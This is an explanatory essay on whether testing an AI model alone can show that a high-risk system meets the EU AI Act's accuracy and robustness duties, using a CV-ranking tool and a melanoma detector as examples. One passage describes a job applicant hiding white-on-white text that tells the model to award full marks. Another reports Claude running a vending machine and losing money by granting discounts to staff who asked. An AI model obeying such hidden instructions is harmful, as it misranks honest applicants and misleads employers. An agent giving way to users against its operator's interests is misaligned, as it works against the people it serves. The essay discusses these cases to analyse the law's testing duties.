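# Whether Model-Level Evaluation Can Establish Accuracy and Robustness for High-Risk AI Systems

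## What is the difference between an AI model and a high-risk AI system?

An AI model is a trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the working product built around one or more models, including the software that feeds them data, the screen on which people see the results, and the settings that turn a raw output into something usable. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants and software that supports medical diagnosis. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust, which roughly means that they must do their task well and keep doing it acceptably when inputs or conditions go wrong. However, much of the testing that AI developers carry out and publish is done on the model rather than the whole system.

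The law treats models and systems separately. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Parliament and the Council of the EU then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the final Act sets duties for systems based on the risks they pose and for general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

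### Where the model ends

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The article does not define "AI model". It defines only the *general-purpose* AI model, and that definition begins with the words "an AI model" without explaining them.

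The Act comes closest to drawing the boundary in *Recital 97* (on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Under the recital, models are essential components of AI systems, but "they do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface.

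The gap in the Act's definitions also appears elsewhere. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, against 43 of AI models. For products that run on neural networks, they propose drawing the boundary between model and system at training. Under their definitions, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts.

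This rule makes most parts of a language-model product easy to classify. The model includes the weights but not the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before every input), the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word), or a database that the product searches while running. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues at one point allow that a filter with trained parameters might count as part of the model, but later treat output filters as system components. The later reading is more useful for testing because a developer can swap a filter without changing the model.

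Companies use the word "model" more loosely, often applying it to a model sold together with its filters and system prompt. Sun and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, which also covers product-level safety filtering. A published "model" score may therefore reflect the whole bundle, and anyone who relies on it has to check which components were running.

### What makes a system high-risk

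The Act divides responsibility for an AI system between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For example, when an employer runs hiring software on its own applicants, the company that sells the software is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

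The provider also specifies the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, and the context and conditions of use, described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk. It also determines what counts as good performance, because Article 3 defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". A high score on some other task therefore does not by itself measure performance as the Act defines it.

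Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product must qualify as an AI system before it can be classified as high-risk. A language model by itself therefore cannot be classified as high-risk, however capable it is. A system can become high-risk by one of two routes.

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as education, migration and employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* that the exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people. In a draft example from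 the European Commission, a system that matches jobseekers with vacancies gets no exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers receive. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads the draft guidelines as covering tools that materially influence employment decisions even when a human makes the final decision.

The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the medical device regulations. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product. For example, medical device law requires this assessment for software that marks suspected tumours on scans. A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property,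 or whose failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excluded functions that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

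General-purpose products are harder to classify because their intended purpose can be almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose in effect includes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Users can also change a system's classification. An employer that turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants has modified its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

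### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. It buys access to a language model from a large developer instead of training its own, and builds the rest of the tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), a collaboration between Italian universities and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes a pipeline of this kind. Software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, encodes it as lists of numbers, scores each candidate's fit and produces a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. In a simpler variant, the language model scores candidates directly from the text.

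In the simpler variant, the applicant uploads a CV, and a document parser extracts the text. The tool inserts that text into a prompt the company has written, together with the job description and an instruction to return a score from 0 to 100. The model returns a score. A threshold, say 70, separates the shortlist from the rest. The interface displays the ranked candidates to a recruiter, who decides whom to invite, and a log records the inputs, the outputs and the recruiter's actions.

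| Part | What it does | Does a test of the model alone cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Document parser | Extracts text from the uploaded CV | No, if the tester supplies clean text |
| Prompt | Combines CV, job description and instructions | Only if the tester uses the tool's own wording |
| Model | Returns a score | Yes |
| Score threshold | Separates the shortlist from the rest | Only if the tester applies the same cut-off |
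| Interface | Displays the ranking | No |
| Recruiter | Decides whom to invite | No |
| Log | Records inputs, scores and decisions | No |

The table includes the recruiter, who is a person rather than a component, because the outcome for the applicant depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking. The prompt is only a partial exception. A language model can't be tested without a prompt, but the developer that trained the model will have used its own, not the hiring company's.

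A fault in any of these parts can make the result wrong even when the model works exactly as it did in testing. For example, if a CV has two columns and the parser runs them together, it may match the dates of one job with the name of another employer, and the model would then score an incorrect work history.

The company that sells the tool, not the model's developer, is legally responsible for ensuring that the finished system complies, as Punzi and colleagues stress. The Act calls this company a downstream provider because it integrates a model into its own system. It may have to ensure compliance with limited knowledge of the model, particularly if the developer keeps the details secret. The Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will supply.

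### Testing the model and testing the system

Model-level evaluation means testing the model by itself on a fixed set of inputs. For the hiring tool, a tester might give the language model a thousand clean CVs and compare its scores with known answers. System-level evaluation means testing the complete system as configured for use, including its users where they affect the outcome. In that case, the tester would upload the original files, keep the company's prompt and threshold, let recruiters use the rankings, and look at whom they invite.

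Either kind of evaluation needs a test set, a collection of cases that the developer has kept out of training. The Act calls this "testing data", and Article 3 ties it to an "independent evaluation of the AI system" before release, so the evaluation it describes is of the system. Each case needs a label, the correct answer against which the tester scores the output. A biopsy can supply the label for a scan, but the label for a job applicant is usually somebody's judgement of who was suitable, so it is less clear what counts as correct.

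Two common measures separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system picks out, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable, and shortlists 80 of the suitable applicants and 90 of the unsuitable ones. Its sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%, and its specificity is 810/900, or 90%. Its statistical accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is 890/1,000, or 89%. A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a tool that rejected everybody would have a statistical accuracy of 90% without finding any suitable applicants.

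If the company lowers the threshold from 70 to 60, the tool might shortlist 90 of the suitable applicants and 200 of the unsuitable ones. Sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to about 78%, although the model is unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe the model at a particular threshold, which the hiring company sets.

Even a faithful test of the whole tool applies only to the kind of data in the test set. A distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the data a system receives in use. If the test CVs came from software engineers and an employer uses the tool to hire nurses, the shift exists from the first day. Other shifts develop over months as applicants or jobs change, and can cause performance to drift.

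Providers have an obvious reason to rely on model-level results, because a model's developer can produce them once for all its customers. But Sun and colleagues point out that even if a model passes rigorous assessment, a system that contains it may not match the model's intended performance once other components are added. The question is therefore whether model-level evaluation can establish that a high-risk AI system, as configured and used for its intended purpose, is accurate and robust when it enters use and stays so throughout its life. To the extent that it cannot, the question is what evidence a provider needs to add from system-level evaluation and from monitoring after release.

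## What does EU law require on accuracy and robustness?

*Article 15* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, has five paragraphs. They set out the results a high-risk AI system must achieve, without numerical thresholds, and leave the technical detail to standards. Four of the five bind the provider. They have to be read with the neighbouring articles on testing, documentation and human oversight to establish what the provider must prove, and whether it must prove it about the model or the system.

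### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it described accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task and warned against confusing it with statistical accuracy, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reaches the same reading from the Act's definition of performance, which refers to the intended purpose. A provider may therefore measure accuracy by sensitivity, specificity or another metric, but must be able to explain why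 the metric suits the task. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

A test of the model can provide part of the evidence on the level of accuracy. For the hiring tool, it can show whether the language model separates suitable from unsuitable applicants when it receives clean text, but not how accurate the finished tool is. Consistency over the lifecycle is even harder to establish, because tests before release, whether of the model or the system, can provide a baseline but can't measure later performance. The Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent", as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. In practice, evaluators assess consistency by looking at how accuracy or robustness scores vary over time. Gardhouse, Oueslati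 and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that this measure has the same flaws as the underlying scores.

Paragraph 2 gives the provider nothing to prove. It tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and methods of measurement.

Under paragraph 3, the provider's instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. A score from a model test may be the wrong figure to declare. If the provider of a hiring tool declared its language model's score on a general reasoning test, it would be reporting the accuracy of one component on a different task. An employer could not learn from that score how many suitable applicants the tool misses.

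Paragraph 4 covers robustness in three parts. The general rule is that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its environment, particularly those that result from interaction with people or other systems. Read literally, this is stricter than paragraph 1, which requires only an *appropriate* level of robustness. A provider that leaves out an available safeguard therefore can't be sure that it complies, even if its system reaches an "appropriate" level.

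A model test can measure some aspects of robustness. A tester can blur an image or delete a date from a CV and measure how much the output changes. Nolte and colleagues equate the legal term "robustness" with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, meaning stable performance when data shift or contain noise. For example, a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine may change the format of the images its model receives. If testers have images from the new machine, they can run the model on them. But a model test won't reveal that a hiring tool's document parser merges two columns, or that an employer's job portal cuts off long CVs.

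The high-risk requirements seem to cover distribution shift, as Nolte and colleagues read them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) correctly lists it among the risks that the requirements do not explicitly address. However, a new scanner is a change in "the environment in which the system operates", and a system whose accuracy falls when the scanner arrives is hardly performing consistently.

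Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small case of failure through interaction with people. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money, partly by giving employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, but the case is relevant to paragraph 4 because the system performed well with one group of users and badly with another.

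The second part of paragraph 4 allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues give three examples: a backup that takes over when a component fails, a safeguard that withholds an output when confidence is too low, and a mechanism that halts the system when it detects an error. These safeguards are built around the model. Testing a backup requires making the component fail and seeing what happens. A model test can help with the confidence safeguard, which works only if the model's confidence scores are reliable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which pairs legal requirements with ways of verifying them, applies its check of confidence scores to the model and its check for drift detection to the data and the process.

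The last part of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the hiring company retrains its model each month on recruiters' decisions. If recruiters mostly invite the people the tool ranked highly, its past rankings shape the examples it learns from, and an early mistake about career changers, for example, could become entrenched. A test on a fixed set of inputs examines only one version of the model and doesn't include this feedback loop. To assess this risk, the company would have to simulate or observe the whole cycle of ranking, decision and retraining.

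Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Nolte and colleagues distinguish paragraphs 4 and 5 by intent, with robustness in paragraph 4 protecting against accidents and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 against deliberate acts. Paragraph 5 lists several attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

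For adversarial examples, a model test comes closest to what the law requires. A tester can make small changes to images to mislead the model and count how often it errs. But the result still depends on the system's other components. For example, an applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award full marks. The parser determines whether the instruction reaches the model, and the company's prompt partly determines whether it works.

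A provider can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if its high-risk system meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy or robustness. The cybersecurity rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

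### Where the evidence comes from

The procedure for demonstrating compliance with Article 15 is in the surrounding articles, not in Article 15 itself. Article 9, on risk management, is the most important of these for testing. It requires the provider to identify and reduce risks continuously throughout the system's lifecycle. As part of that process, the provider must test the high-risk AI system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a minimum success rate or a maximum error rate.

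Suppose the hiring company decides in advance that its tool must reach a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 80%. In the earlier example, a score cut-off of 70 gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so the tool would fail on sensitivity. A cut-off of 60 gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of about 78%, so the tool would fail on specificity. The company would have to find a cut-off in between that meets both requirements, or improve the tool. If it had set the requirements after seeing the results, it could have set them so that the tool passed at either cut-off.

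Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think it partly corrects Article 15 because it applies throughout the system's life, but they doubt that it covers harms that emerge in use and that the provider did not foresee.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and Annex IV sets out its minimum contents. The provider has to list its accuracy metrics and justify them for the particular system. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, it must also give the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for relevant groups of people. A hiring company could not take group figures from a general model test unless that test included comparable applicants doing the same task. Small and medium-sized companies may provide simplified documentation,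 but they must still demonstrate compliance. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers some of the same information in the instructions for use. The instructions must include the accuracy to expect, the foreseeable circumstances in which the system may perform worse or create risks, and the computing hardware it needs. The declared accuracy therefore applies only under the stated conditions, and a deployer that departs from them can no longer rely on it.

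Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Punzi and colleagues turn the duty into questions for providers of recruitment tools, including how they designed the "stop" button or similar procedure. A model test involves no overseer, so it provides no evidence on any of these abilities. Article 14 itself does not require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch.

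Schnitzer and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, measured how much of this part of the Act deals with the technology itself. They used verbs such as "shall" to split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 single obligations. Four raters then sorted these into requirements that address a risk specific to AI, requirements to run a process and requirements to produce documents.

| Article | Subject | Requirements | Of which address AI-specific risks |
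|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | Data | 19 | 11 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | Record-keeping | 8 | 0 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | 16 | 2 |
| 14 | Human oversight | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |
| Total | | 87 | 27 |

Schnitzer and colleagues classify 31% of the requirements as directly addressing a risk specific to AI. The exact share is uncertain, because all four raters were AI engineers or researchers at one institution and they agreed least often about that category. They counted none in Article 9, but risk management under that article can still cover AI-specific risks because it leaves the provider to identify the risks. The 27 requirements are therefore a minimum.

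Before release, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment under Article 43. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of the robustness requirement, explains that this assessment leads to the CE marking, which a high-risk system needs before sale. In most cases, including hiring tools, the provider may carry out the assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote identification, can currently require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

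The company that sells the hiring tool therefore chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the tool has passed. If it relies on the model developer's test instead of testing its own tool, no outside body has to check that decision before employers start using the tool. National market surveillance authorities can examine the documentation later and impose fines.

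AI in regulated products is assessed under the law for that product. For a medical device, the assessment follows the procedure in medical device law but must also cover the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

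### Does the duty attach to the model or the system?

Article 15 uses the word "model" only in paragraph 5, in the passage on attacks. One could argue from that passage that the model itself must be resilient to adversarial inputs, and that a provider must supply a secure model as well as a secure system.

The wording of paragraph 5 supports the opposite reading. It opens with a duty on high-risk AI systems and then requires "technical solutions" that include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated inputs. A filter that catches manipulated CVs before they reach the model is one such measure. Two versions of the hiring tool could share the same easily fooled model, one with a good filter and one without. The version with the filter might comply and the other might not, but a test of the model would give the same result for both. The result of a model test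 therefore proves neither a breach nor compliance.

Nolte and colleagues also read Article 15's requirements as applying to the entire system. They point out that machine-learning research on robustness mostly studies models, so the available methods measure something narrower than the law requires. They propose assessing each component and then aggregating the results.

However, a system's accuracy cannot always be calculated from separate tests of its parts. Suppose the parser reads 95% of CVs correctly, the model scores 90% of correctly read CVs correctly, and every misread CV gets a wrong score. The tool is then right in 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of cases, provided the 90% was measured on the kinds of CV that the parser reads correctly. If the model does worse on those than on the tester's clean sample, the true figure is lower, and only a test of the two parts together would reveal it.

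Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a related mismatch in the purpose of testing. Most evaluation in machine learning is "learner-centric", meaning that it compares models with one another. High-risk uses call for "application-centric" evaluation, in which performance depends on the wider system. Article 15 implicitly requires application-centric evaluation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that developers seeking to comply could default to the learner-centric evaluation they already practise.

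Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that even a test of the whole system would capture what matters for AI agents. In their view, the concepts in Article 15 suit an image classifier, which can be scored against labelled pictures. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to use as a label. They consider robustness the Act's most useful concept for agents, but think the Act treats it too narrowly. Article 15 emphasises technical faults, backups and biased feedback, and largely leaves out agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. Their criticism is weaker for a hiring tool that returns a score, although its labels also depend on someone's judgement.

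There was no case law on the accuracy requirement when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on these articles, which could clarify the point. On the current text, the argument that the duty applies to the system is much stronger.

### The separate duties on general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act supports this reading because it shows that EU legislators wrote an explicit duty to evaluate models when they wanted one. It covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, with potential for large effects on the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Their providers must evaluate the *model*, using standardised protocols and adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

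That evaluation is meant to identify systemic risks rather than measure accuracy at a particular task, so it serves a different purpose from Article 15. The voluntary code of practice that spells out the duty lists four risks that every such provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Poor shortlisting of job applicants is not on the list, so a developer could meet its obligations under Article 55 without measuring how well its model ranks nurses' CVs.

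Gardhouse and colleagues nonetheless regard these duties as the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents. The code combines evaluation with risk scenarios, outside evaluators and repeated reassessment, which might expose failures that a single accuracy score would miss. It also requires developers to test models in ways that bring out their abilities in practice, including with tools or a scaffold (software that lets a language model work through a task in steps). Even the Act's rules for models therefore don't treat testing the model alone as sufficient.

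These duties do not apply to most models. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not regulate models built for one narrow task. For example, if a company develops a model that only marks suspected tumours on scans, its legal duty of accuracy comes entirely from the system in which it supplies the model.

### When the duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July. Some secondary accounts give other adoption dates. The European Parliament's timeline, for example, gives 29 May.

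The amendment postponed Articles 9 to 15 and the provider's related duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Older guides still give the original dates. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

The amendment may also change which law contains the accuracy duty for some products. It removed machinery from the direct scope of these articles, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, including medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. Limiting the articles in this way must not lower the overall level of protection.

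The Act also exempts systems lawfully released before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment's recital on this exemption gives no example of a significant change, so it is unclear whether replacing the language model in an otherwise unchanged hiring tool would count.

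## Who decides what level of accuracy or robustness is appropriate?

The AI Act sets no minimum score for accuracy or robustness, so the provider makes the first decision. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it gains a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and that they bear the burden of proving otherwise. Standards are voluntary, and providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways. They must currently do so for accuracy and robustness, because no harmonised standard for either exists yet.

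### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break the provider's decision on accuracy into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each combines a judgement about acceptable errors with a technical method for applying it.

Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in images of moles. They start from a real app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Because melanoma is so rare in the general population, a detector that always answers "no" could score about as well. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. The always-"no" detector is right about the other 9,980, or 99.8% of the group, but misses all 20 who are ill. A second detector finds 18 of the 20 but flags 500 healthy people.

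| Metric | Always "no" | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 50% | 92.5% |

The useless detector, which always answers "no", ranks first on statistical accuracy and last on balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy doesn't determine how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. A provider could count each missed melanoma as equal to U false alarms. The always-"no" detector then has a penalty of 20U, and the second detector has a penalty of 2U + 500. The second detector has the lower penalty only if U is above about 28, so someone has to decide whether missing a melanoma is more than about 28 times as bad as sending a healthy person for a check-up. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even the existence of a valid U is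 ethically controversial, since it implies that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

The second choice is how to balance several metrics. Many developers combine sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, into a single number called the F1 score. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 50% precision has the same F1 score, 0.64, as one with 50% sensitivity and 90% precision, but the second misses five times as many melanomas. Developers can adjust the formula to favour one metric, but the adjustment has a non-linear effect, which makes it hard for an outside auditor to work out what the developer prioritised. Reporting the metrics separately is more transparent, but the provider must then set a minimum for each, which again means deciding how to balance them.

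The third choice is the test data, which should resemble the people on whom the system will be used. Developers usually try to do this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or age, the same in each part of the data. Matching many characteristics at once takes a very large dataset, so developers often match them one by one. A test set can then have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but hardly any black women, and a weakness in that group could go unnoticed. The provider also has to decide how to treat statistical uncertainty, for example whether the whole range of plausible scores must meet the minimum or only the central estimate.

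The fourth choice is the minimum level of performance. Human performance is an obvious starting point, but the benchmark could be the average dermatologist or the best one. The minimum also depends on what the system is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. If the software replaces the dermatologists' check-ups, they argue, it has to perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to the general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. A company that develops only the underlying model may not know which role its customers have in mind, so it can't set the minimum for them.

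The designers of a public benchmark also make these four choices, but they make them for learner-centric evaluation, so a good result shows only that a model beat the others. The best of ten melanoma detectors may not be good enough to replace a dermatologist, and the eighth-best may be adequate as a second check.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the Act as calling for application-centric evaluation instead, because it ties accuracy to the intended purpose and because the Commission told the standards bodies that accuracy assessments must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A ranking of models covers neither the purpose nor these risks. This reading is convincing, although their own example only compares the model's predictions with labelled images, leaving out the person who takes the photograph and the doctor who reads the result. A provider that tests the complete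 system has to make all four choices again for that test.

### Robustness of what, to what, and by how much

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, so a provider has to decide which changes matter and how to measure performance. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, one technical report that the EU standards bodies have adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No real system can do that. The study instead separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what" and adds a threshold for how much deterioration to tolerate.

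"Robustness of what" means choosing the aspect of performance that must stay stable. For a filter that selects videos for children, it matters most that the videos it lets through are safe, even if it blocks some harmless ones. For a system that detects shoplifters, a shop may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves. A change in lighting could double the system's false alarms without affecting the share of thieves it catches, so the system would be robust to that change if measured by sensitivity but not if measured by false alarm rate.

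*Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much "robustness to what" can vary. Both studies tested the same broad type of neural network and measured how well it separated positive from negative cases before and after a change. The first study looked for kidney cancer in tissue images and altered the images with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The second trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. A model that withstood all six attacks might still do badly on patients from another country, so calling a medical model "robust" means little unless the provider says which change it is robust to.

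The tolerance is also unspecified. Suppose the hiring tool's sensitivity is 88% on typed CVs and 84% on scanned ones. The tool fails if the provider requires at least 85% under all listed conditions, but passes if the provider allows a drop of up to five percentage points. The Act doesn't indicate which rule to use. *Lost in Vagueness* recommends less tolerance where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions, but gives no figures.

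The study focuses on changes to the input. Article 15 would also require the hiring company's list to include faults inside the system, such as a crashed document parser or a lost connection to the language model.

### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Even if a provider makes all these choices carefully, several models may satisfy them equally well. Two models might each be right about 80% of applicants but wrong about different ones, so some applicants' results depend on which model the provider happens to pick. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that it matters legally because the Act's documentation rules mention accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall accuracy.

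The study proposes measuring the disagreement with a conflict ratio. A provider trains many models, keeps those whose statistical accuracy is close to the best, and runs them all on the same person's data. The conflict ratio is the share of these models that give the minority answer. If 400 of 500 models would shortlist an applicant and 100 would not, the ratio is 100/500, or 0.2. The maximum is 0.5, which occurs when the models split evenly.

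In one experiment, the researchers trained decision trees, which are simple models that sort cases through a series of questions, on COMPAS, a US dataset on predicting reoffending. With 500 comparable trees, at least one disagreed with the others in about 48% of cases. An exhaustive search found more than two million comparable trees, but the share of disputed cases rose only to about 52%. A provider could therefore find most of the disputed cases without much computing. It would have to vary the training data as well as the model's settings, because in the study's other experiments, comparing models trained on identical data greatly understated the disagreement.

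A single dissenting tree was enough to count a person toward the 48%, so the figure does not mean that the outcome was arbitrary for half the people. The result also depends on which models count as "comparable". In an experiment on US employment data, the best model was right about 78% of the time, and the researchers accepted models up to ten percentage points worse. A stricter limit would exclude some models and could reduce the measured disagreement.

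The study recommends that providers give deployers a tool for checking conflict ratios, and that deployers involve a person in highly disputed cases. It acknowledges that its advice to deployers goes beyond their current duties. Its reading of the law is plausible but not certain. The documentation rules refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", and the instructions for use need to cover performance for them only "when appropriate". Providers also usually can't know in advance which individuals deployers will assess.

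A low conflict ratio doesn't show that a prediction is correct, because all the models may share the same mistake. Calculating the ratio also requires retraining the model many times, which a hiring company that rents a language model from a large developer probably can't do. The company could compare different prompts or different rented models instead, but the study did not test that.

### The state of the standards

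The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC, the partnership of the two main European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard specifies how AI providers should define, implement and maintain a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It concerns the organisation's procedures, so a hiring company that follows it gains no presumption that its tool is accurate or robust.

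The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects. The standards bodies nevertheless planned to cover both in one draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, but have since split them into two. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists accuracy as Part 4 of the series and robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026.

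| Document | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development since August |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | In development since August |

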